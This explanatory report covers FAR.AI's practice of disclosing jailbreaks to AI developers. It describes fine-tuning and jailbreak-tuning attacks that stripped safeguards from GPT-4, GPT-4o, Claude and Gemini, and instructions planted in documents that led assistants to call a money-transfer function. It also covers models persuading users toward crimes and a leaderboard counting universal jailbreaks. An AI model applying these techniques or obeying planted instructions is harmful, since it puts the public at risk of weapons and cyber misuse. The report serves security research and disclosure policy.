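# How FAR.AI discloses jailbreaks and red-teaming findings to AI developers

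## What FAR.AI tests, and how disclosure of security flaws works

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research institute that tests whether people can get around the protections on advanced AI models. When its researchers find a way, they have to decide whom to tell, how much to publish, and how long to wait before publishing. Software security researchers have faced the same decisions for decades. Most of them now follow responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell a product's maker about a flaw and give it time to act before they publish. This procedure only partly suits AI models.

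### FAR.AI's work

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins co-founded FAR.AI in 2022, and Gleave is its chief executive. He has a PhD in AI from Berkeley and worked briefly at Google DeepMind, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. Much of the institute's research concerns robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working as intended when someone picks inputs to make it fail. In an early example from July 2023, its researchers published a simple strategy that consistently beat Go programs stronger than any human player, according to FAR.AI's *News* page. The institute raised over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, supports one of FAR.AI's funders, the AI Safety Fund, so some of the institute's money comes indirectly from companies whose models it tests.

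FAR.AI tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, including OpenAI. Before GPT-5 launched in 2025, FAR.AI's testers got past all of the model's real-time protections, and OpenAI mitigated the problem before release. FAR.AI withheld the details for what it called "a responsible disclosure period" in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Such agreements can give testers far more access than customers get. OpenAI has said it gave another outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, unreleased prototypes of its protections, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the institute could test the parts separately. Neither the newsletter nor Gleave's biography sets out what FAR.AI may publish under its own agreements.

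When FAR.AI works for governments, it tests models that are already on the market. In February 2026 it announced a three-year contract with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. FAR.AI leads a consortium that will model the risk of AI helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, build tests for that risk, attack models to see how well they resist, and brief the Commission. The contract is part of a €9.08 million, six-lot tender, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* traced to the Commission's powers under Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the Act. FAR.AI's client is therefore a regulator rather than the developer, and its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), includes no terms for publishing results and no rule for when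 a developer would be told of a flaw.

FAR.AI also tests released models on its own initiative and publishes what it finds. In 2026 it did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it launched a leaderboard that compares the protections of several companies' models. This work needs no client and no more access than any customer has, and the testers choose what to publish and when. They are still bound by the developers' terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that in early 2024 these terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. By then companies had suspended the accounts of some good-faith researchers without warning.

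### Jailbreaks, safeguards and related terms

Safeguards are the measures that enforce rules about what an AI model may do. Suppose a puzzle magazine runs a chatbot that may give readers hints for its crossword but never the answers. Its safeguards are the training that teaches the model to decline, a filter that scans each reply for the answer words, and a monitor that flags readers who repeatedly ask for answers. On a commercial model, safeguards do the same job for requests about weapons or cyberattacks.

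A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a reader might find a wording that makes the chatbot print the answer to 14 across. If the same wording works for nearly every clue in every issue, the jailbreak is universal. In AI safety, the term covers techniques that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as chemical weapons. Universal jailbreaks are more severe because an attacker can keep asking the follow-up questions a real project would require.

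Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. For example, a crossword magazine might pay a few fans to spend a week attacking its chatbot before launch. In traditional security, a red team works with the owner's permission. AI researchers use the word more loosely, and often apply it to tests they run on public models without being asked.

A fine-tuning API is a paid service that lets customers train a developer's model further on their own data. A hotel chain might use one to teach a model its house style for room descriptions. This extra training creates a security problem because it changes the same internal numbers that make the model refuse harmful requests, so it can weaken or remove those refusals.

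Much of what red teams learn is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a list of every wording that got answers out of the crossword chatbot would help the magazine fix the chatbot, but it would also help people cheat.

### How researchers report flaws in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo-sharing program lets strangers open private albums. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that brokers such reports, describes what should happen next. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company. The company confirms it and replies quickly with a repair plan and a release date. The researcher agrees to publish nothing before that date, an agreement called an embargo.

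Before the agreed publication day, the researcher may test the fix and tell the company if it fails. Towards the end of this period, both sides draft advisories, the public notices that tell users what is wrong and how to get the fix, and comment on each other's drafts. They also obtain a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue so that everyone refers to it by the same name. Companies that build on the program may receive the patch early. Both sides publish on the agreed day. The researcher gets public credit, and CERT/CC's notices name the reporter unless the reporter asks to stay anonymous.

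CERT/CC's role in this dates from December 1988, weeks after the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, had spread through defence and research computers. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It reasoned that the networks held too many kinds of system for any one organisation to keep the necessary expertise in-house, so the centre would keep a list of the right people and put them in touch quickly. CERT issued an advisory about a flaw in a file-transfer program that month.

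The most consequential change came on 9 October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) committed to publishing reported flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the company had a patch, with exceptions for unusual cases. Some people wanted faster publication, and others wanted the flaws kept secret. At the time, Government Technology quoted Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, as saying that the "bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT also declined to publish exploits, the working code that takes advantage of a flaw, because it believed that far more people suffer from malicious use of exploits than benefit from having them.

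CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains the 45-day rule and the argument for publishing even when no fix exists. In CERT/CC's experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have no choice but to go public to force the company to act. A deadline encourages them to wait while still pressing the company to fix the flaw.

CERT/CC steps in mainly when a company never answers, when the researcher and the company disagree about severity, or when the flaw affects many companies at once. It checks the report and may decline it. If it takes the case, it contacts the companies, sets a publication date and circulates a draft, typically one or two weeks beforehand. If a company doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. It tells researchers that they own the information they report and may disclose it at any time.

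### Where AI models strain the procedure

A programmer can usually fix a conventional bug by rewriting the faulty line of code, and anyone can check whether a given copy of the program has the new line. A jailbreak instead exploits a gap in the rules a language model has learned from enormous amounts of data. Nobody wrote those rules, and perhaps nobody fully understands them. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* acknowledges that with AI it is not always clear "what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean". The developer may be able to add a filter, or may have to retrain the filter or the model and then check that the retraining has broken nothing else. In other cases, nobody may yet know how to solve the problem. FAR.AI said in its 2025 newsletter that "there are still no technical solutions to many of the problems we find".

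Security researchers disagree about how much this should matter. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software flaws to need a specialised process. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) also describes the opposing view, that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. That seems right for reporting, since the harm is the same, but it doesn't settle what the company should do next.

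Companies have mostly kept jailbreaks out of their ordinary channels for reporting security flaws. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 91% for flaws defined by conventional security goals such as keeping data private.

Timing is also harder to decide. CERT/CC lengthens its embargo when a repair requires deep changes, for instance to the core of an operating system, and shortens it when a threat is especially serious. A jailbreak that draws out weapons advice and has no known remedy falls under both exceptions, so there are grounds for both a longer and a shorter embargo. The case for an advisory is weaker than usual because, while users of faulty software can install a patch or switch the program off, users of a hosted chatbot can do nothing about somebody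 else's misuse of it. A public warning therefore puts pressure on the developer more than it protects anyone directly. However, a developer that has a fix can apply it to a hosted model for all customers at once. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

A jailbreak may need to be reported to several companies, because it can work on models they built separately. Ordinary software bugs are normally one company's problem, though shared components can spread them among products. CERT/CC handled a case involving many companies in spring 2025, described in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Two outside researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several services with almost identical wording. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other on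 seven. CERT/CC rated each as low in severity on its own but thought their reach made them more serious.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its advisory on 25 April, which gave the first group 50 days' notice and X 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services, but the only company statement in the advisory is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. The advisory lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although it also names DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked.

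Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so without a coordinator, whoever discovers a universal flaw has to notify each affected developer separately. Their remedy is a reporting form that can send one submission to several recipients, including CERT/CC. Gleave wants an independent clearinghouse for the same purpose.

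Publication carries a different risk. CERT's compromise of 2000 relied on the time skilled people need to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. With many jailbreaks, that takes almost no time, because the exploit may be a passage of ordinary text that anyone with an account can paste. Even a careful summary may reveal the idea behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, conclude that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe while the affected models remain unpatched, because attackers could use it to obtain dangerous information.

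A flaw described as "fixed" may therefore be only partly fixed. In the crossword chatbot example, the magazine can block the exact sentence that a reader reported, but somebody who rephrases it may still get the answer. To block the whole class of attack, the magazine has to train its filter to recognize what the successful wordings have in common, without making it refuse people who want a legitimate hint. A researcher who retests only the original sentence cannot tell which of the two repairs the magazine made.

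People disagree about how hard the broader repair is. Google has defended excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right about different attacks, since the reply covers only some methods and FAR.AI itself has found problems it cannot solve. But developers should still block attacks that are already public, even if jailbreaks in general are hard to fix. In May 2026 FAR.AI reported that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

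## Fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, FAR.AI published three studies of how customers can use fine-tuning APIs to remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI added new checks during those years, and FAR.AI's researchers got past them each time.

### GPT-4, December 2023

OpenAI opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected customers in November 2023. A filter rejected training sets that contained too much harmful material. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) found that the filter stopped the crudest attack, training the model on openly harmful answers, but that harmless data could also make the model give harmful answers. After they trained GPT-4 on 100 questions with safe answers, it gave fully harmful replies to 71% of 520 test requests, up from under 1%. Training on passages from books had a smaller effect,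 and training on a thousand ordinary instructions had almost none.

A customer might therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The customer might not notice, because the effect depended partly on how users worded their requests. The worst of the altered models complied with 81% of harmful requests in one wording, but with 3.5% when the testers asked plainly.

The team also hid small amounts of harmful data among innocent examples. When it added 15 hostile question-and-answer pairs about Hillary Clinton to a set of more than 2,000, the share of GPT-4's replies about her that were negative rose from 5% to 30%. With 30 pairs, every reply was negative. Other fine-tuned versions gave out private email addresses or inserted an attacker's web address into code. The team also attacked two new tools for building assistants on GPT-4, one for reading uploaded documents and one for operating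 other software. Instructions planted in a document could make an assistant call a test function for transferring money.

Pelrine and colleagues put their datasets on a public website and printed many of their prompts in the paper's appendices. They thanked OpenAI for API credits but did not say they had told OpenAI about the results. The paper has no ethics statement. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) announced the work on 20 December in a blog post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*. They hoped to help developers see where they needed better defences, but again mentioned no prior notice. OpenAI may still have been warned, but GPT-4 fine-tuning had been open to customers for seven weeks at most, which limits how early any warning could have come.

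### Gleave's disclosure rule

In early 2024, Gleave told Nathan Labenz in *Exploitable by Default*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that if FAR.AI found a vulnerability in a leading model, it would "definitely tell the developer first" and give them a chance to respond before publication. He had no fixed deadline because the right period depended on how long he expected a mitigation to take, but four weeks to three months generally seemed right to him. He did not say in this answer whether OpenAI had received advance notice of the GPT-4 findings.

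Some flaws would outlast any such period, and Gleave thought the fine-tuning vulnerability was one of them. Making fine-tuning safe would take substantial research progress, and until then the best a developer could do was restrict access to the API. A real fix might take years, so Gleave preferred to publish, although he thought the paper would probably cause slightly more attacks.

One of Gleave's reasons was that the attacks were obvious. He didn't think capable adversaries such as governments would learn much from the paper, though less sophisticated attackers might get some ideas. He also said that the risks were not yet causing massive immediate harm, and that far more researchers who could work on the problem were outside the companies' safety teams than inside them. Governments were debating how to regulate AI, and Gleave thought that policymakers and voters needed to know how safe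 the models were. If nobody outside the companies knew about the failures, the companies would have a strong incentive to play them down, even with the best intentions. He suggested that government agencies might one day receive these reports and decide what to publish, which could be better than leaving the choice to individual researchers.

Gleave's claim that the attacks were obvious is well supported. Several other teams published fine-tuning attacks on less capable models in 2023, so keeping quiet about GPT-4 would have hidden little from a determined attacker. His argument that the harm was limited may not hold for more capable models. He acknowledged this elsewhere in the interview, saying that if a model has already given somebody plans for a nuclear weapon, it is little comfort that the developer later detects the misuse and closes the account.

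Labenz accepted the reasoning but was more reluctant to publish. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and found that it would carry out spear phishing, a scam tailored to a particular victim, when he openly told it to. He reported this to OpenAI. The same prompt worked when GPT-4 launched in March 2023 and on later versions. Labenz waited about a year to post about it because the attack was so easy that he worried about popularising it. By then the latest version refused his original prompt. He could still get around the refusal, but he didn't publish the wording that worked.

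Gleave called this reluctance "very reasonable" and admitted that he had no "great principled way of deciding on these trade-offs". He wanted evidence on whether people start using an attack after someone publishes it. Without it, neither he nor Labenz could show that the other was too cautious or too open.

Gleave suggested some options between silence and full release. Researchers can demonstrate a related ability that is less useful to criminals, such as writing personalised, manipulative messages instead of phishing emails. They can report that an attack was easy but withhold the prompt, as Labenz did. They can also publish in a dry academic style with little publicity. Gleave doubted that many criminal gangs read every machine-learning paper, so this might give defenders a few extra months. But policymakers don't read those papers either, and informing them was one of his reasons for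 publishing.

FAR.AI publicized its GPT-4 findings. It released the datasets and turned the findings into short stories for its blog, in which a malicious user called Alice exploits an innocent user called Bob.

### GPT-4o, August to October 2024

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4o in August, it had added a second check to its screening of training data. It tested each customer's fine-tuned model and blocked those whose answers broke its usage policy. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested these defences in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a wider study of data poisoning, which corrupts a model by adding a little bad material to its training data. They attacked four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and 24 models whose weights anyone can download. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, although the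 reverse seemed true of Google's Gemma 2 series.

The new check blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the team trained on a mixture containing openly harmful answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which didn't have this check, learned moderate amounts of harmful behaviour from the same data. The check was erratic on other material. It passed a version of GPT-4o with a near-maximum bias against Joe Biden, yet in one run it blocked GPT-4o after training on only passages from books.

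The team then tried a variant called jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be susceptible to a particular jailbreak. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that came with the jailbreak before this training and 4% afterwards. OpenAI's checks did not stop the training. The blog post *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 30 October 2024) reports that the team thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out that afternoon. This supports Gleave's view that such attacks are obvious, but it also means that an attacker who read about the idea would need very little time to use it.

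The researchers released their code but kept the altered models private. In a statement on safeguards, they said that two of their three harmful datasets were already public. They had checked the third, a set of biased political commentary, and judged it no worse than what appears in mainstream media. The paper also includes the wording of the jailbreak, which Microsoft had described publicly that June.

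Neither the safeguards statement nor the blog post mentions telling OpenAI. If FAR.AI did notify OpenAI about GPT-4o, it did so at most three months before the blog post, because OpenAI had only opened the service in August. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow recorded such a notice in a single sentence of *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, a post about a different fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o. They wrote that they had shared their findings with OpenAI earlier that year.

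### Claude and Gemini, 2025

In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July and tested five OpenAI models, including the then-recent GPT-4.1, along with three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku.

The researchers scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). Models trained with the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning consistently scored close to 1, and several newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. A training run on a commercial model cost about $50 on average, and the attack on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour from start to finish.

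In earlier research, jailbreaks that made a model more willing to help often made its answers worse. Jailbreak-tuning mostly avoided this. Three of the four OpenAI models the team checked scored about as well on a general-knowledge test after tuning as before. But the harmfulness score measures whether a reply is direct, specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. The results therefore show that the altered models were willing to help with weapons and other crimes, but not how much practical help they could give. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and pointed out that a public test of dangerous knowledge could serve as a manual.

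OpenAI screened fine-tuning jobs, and so did Amazon's Bedrock service, which the team used to fine-tune Claude. Bedrock's screening was strict enough to reject harmless passages from books, but the researchers still got past it. Google's Vertex AI service had no such screening, although FAR.AI's first paper had shown more than a year earlier why a developer might want it.

This time FAR.AI released much more material, in a public toolkit called HarmTune. It contains the harmful datasets, versions of them mixed with innocent data, and the scripts for training and evaluation. Developers can use it to check their own services against known attacks, but attackers can use the same files. The argument that these attacks are obvious is a better reason to publish the idea than to publish the files, because someone who could have thought of the attack on their own would still have had to build the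 data.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* is also the only one of the three papers that mentions prior notice. In an impact statement in the appendix, Murphy and colleagues wrote that they had "coordinated with some affected companies to share our findings prior to publication", which gave those companies time to add safeguards. They didn't name the companies, date the notice or describe any reply. The word "some" suggests that they left out at least one company, possibly Amazon or one of the three developers. It's also unclear which publication they meant. FAR.AI had described the attack on GPT-4o in October 2024 and the attacks on Claude and Gemini in February 2025, so a notice just before the July paper would have given the companies little information that wasn't already public.

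The rest of the impact statement resembles Gleave's 2024 reasoning. It again argued that the attack was straightforward and that motivated adversaries would probably find it without help. But it did not repeat the argument that immediate harm was limited. It warned instead that companies would soon offer fine-tuning on more capable models, and that waiting until then to study the problem could lead to much greater harm.

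### How the rule fits the record

Gleave's period of four weeks to three months makes sense only if a developer can do something useful in that time, and OpenAI sometimes could. By the time of FAR.AI's 2023 paper, OpenAI's filter already blocked a dataset that Zhan and colleagues had earlier used to remove GPT-4's safeguards. By August 2024, the filter was also catching ordinary harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4o. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the attacks from FAR.AI's 2023 paper no longer worked on current systems.

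In late 2023, the filter blocked the earlier team's data, but GPT-4 was still vulnerable to all of FAR.AI's fine-tuning attacks. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported in late 2025 that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were still vulnerable, with harmfulness scores close to 100% after jailbreak-tuning. Gleave was right that no ordinary embargo would cover this problem. If FAR.AI had held back its first paper until fine-tuning was safe, it would still have been waiting almost two years later.

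It is hard to tell whether publication helped. FAR.AI's papers and posts do not attribute any of OpenAI's changes to FAR.AI's reports, and they quote no response from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about fine-tuning. OpenAI may have strengthened its checks because of FAR.AI's work, other teams' work, or its own testing. Bowen and colleagues had to infer how the checks worked from their own experiments, since OpenAI had not published full details. Nobody in these sources tracked whether attackers used the published methods, so the possible harm is also unmeasured.

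The record supports treating the finding and the attack files differently. OpenAI could block a known dataset, so giving it the files a few weeks before release could have protected against people who simply copied them. There was less reason to delay the general warning that fine-tuning removes safeguards, because OpenAI had no complete fix to prepare and other researchers were already publishing similar results. FAR.AI made more use of this distinction in 2026, when it published some results with the attack details redacted and Gleave argued that developers could fix many jailbreaks quickly.

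## Private reports, fixes and redacted results, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, FAR.AI began to report what developers did after it told them about a flaw. The table compares five of its tests using FAR.AI's own accounts, which often leave out dates and the details of fixes.

| Test | Developers told | Stage | Reported change | What FAR.AI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion evaluation, 2025 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | After the models' release | Newer models complied less | Results, code and test |
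| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Not recorded | Mitigation, no details | One sentence |
| GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI | Before release | Mitigation before release | The result, without the method |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | None recorded | After release | None recorded | Results and an outline of the attacks |
| AI Security Leaderboard, July 2026 | "Frontier companies" | After the models' release, before publication | None recorded | A redacted report |

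### The persuasion evaluation, 2025

Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same models would try to persuade someone to commit one.

Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to kidnapping for ransom. The model under test chats with a second model, which plays a user with an opinion on the topic. A third model judges whether the first one tried to persuade the user. The full paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), counts a message as an attempt if it seems meant to change or strengthen what someone believes or plans to do, whether or not it works. This meant the researchers didn't have to test arguments for terrorism on real people, but they couldn't tell whether the arguments would have convinced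 anyone.

Many models complied when simply asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a user should join ISIS. GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time on clearly harmful topics, and Claude Opus 4, a more cautious model, still complied in about 30% of cases. Since a plain request was enough, FAR.AI had no attack method to keep secret, and it released the code and the evaluation publicly.

Some of the answers broke Google's policies for Gemini. Kowal and colleagues told Google, which "quickly started work" on the problem for future models. By 20 August 2025, willingness to persuade on extreme topics was more than 50 percentage points lower in the latest version of Gemini 2.5 than in the versions they first tested. According to FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the institute also told OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made far fewer attempts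 than earlier models. Anthropic's drop must have been less than 50 points, because Claude Opus 4 had started at only about 30%.

FAR.AI said in the newsletter that its disclosure of the evaluation and its testing of GPT-5 had led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The claim is most convincing for Google, which reportedly began work after hearing from FAR.AI and then released an improved version of the same model. But FAR.AI did not date any of the notices. The paper had been public since June, so the companies could have learned of the problem without a private report.

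A before-and-after comparison cannot settle the question, because a developer changes many things between versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), FAR.AI's own retest, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same topics.

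The researchers found that the rate swung widely across a year of Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend. The drop in August 2025 may have been one of these swings, or Google may have made a real fix and then lost it when it trained the next model. The rate also depended on how long the model was set to reason. Gemini 3 Pro made the attempt about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly, much more often than its predecessor, and about 25% of the time when set to reason at length, slightly less often than its predecessor.

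OpenAI's and Anthropic's improvements lasted longer, which is consistent with a deliberate effort, but FAR.AI did not record what either company changed. The original study included Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, but the retest covered only the three companies that had received reports, so it lacked a useful comparison with companies that FAR.AI had not told. Because the evaluation was public, a developer could also have trained its models to do well on those 600 topics without making them more careful in general.

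Google probably did not lack information by the time of the retest. Kowal and colleagues pointed out that Google's own safety report had described Gemini 3 Pro as more likely to manipulate people than earlier models were. FAR.AI's disclosure may have helped in 2025, but it did not ensure that Google would keep checking for the same failure.

### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, 2025

FAR.AI announced in its 2025 newsletter that it had found "critical vulnerabilities" in the safeguards of both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, including those against CBRN misuse, and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to mitigate the risks. Anthropic had launched Opus 4 in May 2025 with a new set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI did not say whether it got past Opus 4's filters, whether it tested them before or after the launch, or what Anthropic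 did in response. It also did not explain why it withheld these details. The reason could be a contract, an embargo or its own judgement.

According to the newsletter, FAR.AI also found that GPT-5's new safeguards protected against CBRN misuse better than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. The real-time safeguards that its testers bypassed act during a conversation. Companies can also review accounts afterwards and ban people who misuse them, so an attacker who gets past every real-time safeguard may still be noticed, although a banned attacker can often open another account.

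This is the clearest example among the five tests of a private report followed by a fix. Testing before deployment avoids much of the usual difficulty over when to disclose, because attackers don't yet have the product and the developer can delay the launch if it needs more time.

It is less clear whether OpenAI blocked a whole class of attacks or only the one that FAR.AI used. FAR.AI said it was still discussing further improvements with OpenAI. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, so some of the changes before launch may have come from his team's findings.

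FAR.AI planned to share more about the GPT-5 test after a disclosure period, but it did not set an end date. A period within Gleave's usual range of four weeks to three months, counted from the launch in August 2025, would have ended by November. FAR.AI's leaderboard report of July 2026 covers two later OpenAI models but does not include the further details of the GPT-5 test. Until FAR.AI or OpenAI publishes them, outsiders cannot check the fix, and other developers cannot use the account to check their own models for the same weakness.

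### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026

FAR.AI published its test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without saying whether it had notified the developer. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every harmful request when they asked plainly, but each of three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain they tested. One of these, a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time and would take an attacker about 15 minutes.

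The post ends with a general rule that FAR.AI discloses vulnerabilities to developers "when patchable" and shares "unpatched or unpatchable" ones with the wider community, so that companies, policymakers and researchers can make informed decisions. This is narrower than Gleave's promise in 2024 to tell the developer first about any vulnerability in a leading model. The rule is also hard to apply because "unpatched" includes flaws that a developer could fix but hasn't.

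DeepSeek cannot repair downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it could add filters to its own online service, where Struppek and colleagues carried out all three attacks. DeepSeek would have learned little from a private notice about the old jailbreak that it couldn't already find on social media. FAR.AI had a better reason to contact the company first about the other two attacks, which would take an attacker about 45 minutes and two and a half hours.

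### The AI Security Leaderboard, July 2026

On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI launched a public ranking of the safeguards on leading commercial models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The attacks used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests were technical questions that did not mention a harmful purpose, and the other half made the purpose obvious.

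Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it failed on more than half at either stage. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
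|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini the figures were 46% and 2%. Both models resisted requests about biological weapons better than those in the other domains. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave suggested that developers had concentrated on biology first and that the other areas may never have become a top priority.

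The counts are probably too low. Other AI models graded the answers, and when the team compared their grades with human judgements of 600 answers, it found that the models had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. As in FAR.AI's fine-tuning studies, though, the scores did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

The zeros for Claude and GPT also need careful reading, because the team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful but cost more to run. In the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI called the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and said it had deliberately withheld some attacks. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models, but that a persistent expert can still find one.

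#### Who received the details

FAR.AI's public report gives the overall results and describes the kinds of technique the team used, but leaves out details that could help someone repeat the attacks. One chart of the most and least useful techniques labels them by number instead of name. The report also includes two shortened examples of harmful answers, and FAR.AI sent the full conversations privately to the companies concerned.

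"Frontier companies" received the full report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can request it by giving their name, organisation and intended use. Timm and colleagues did not explain how FAR.AI decides which requests to approve.

The redactions hide the combinations of techniques that worked, which would help an attacker more than the leaderboard's basic techniques. Many of the basic techniques were already on public forums, so hiding their general nature would have achieved little. This approach was more cautious than FAR.AI's public release of its HarmTune toolkit a year earlier.

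Attackers can still learn from the public version which models are easiest to break. It includes an estimate that someone with FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok's cyber safeguards for $24. Timm and colleagues warned that people refused by one model could look for another, and the ranking makes that search a little quicker. However, an attacker could learn much the same by trying public techniques on four models, while a government buying AI services would struggle to make the comparison. That is a good reason to publish the ranking and withhold the working attacks.

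#### How long the companies had

FAR.AI did not say when it sent the companies the report, but the testing dates set some limits on how much notice they had. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, at most 16 days before publication. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June, so Google could have had up to 30 days if FAR.AI passed on each result as it came in. FAR.AI had also done preliminary runs on Gemini and an older Grok model, so it could have warned both companies sooner, though it does not mention an earlier warning in the report. Going by these dates, SpaceXAI had less than Gleave's four-week minimum to deal with the Grok 4.5 results, and Google had slightly more than four weeks at best.

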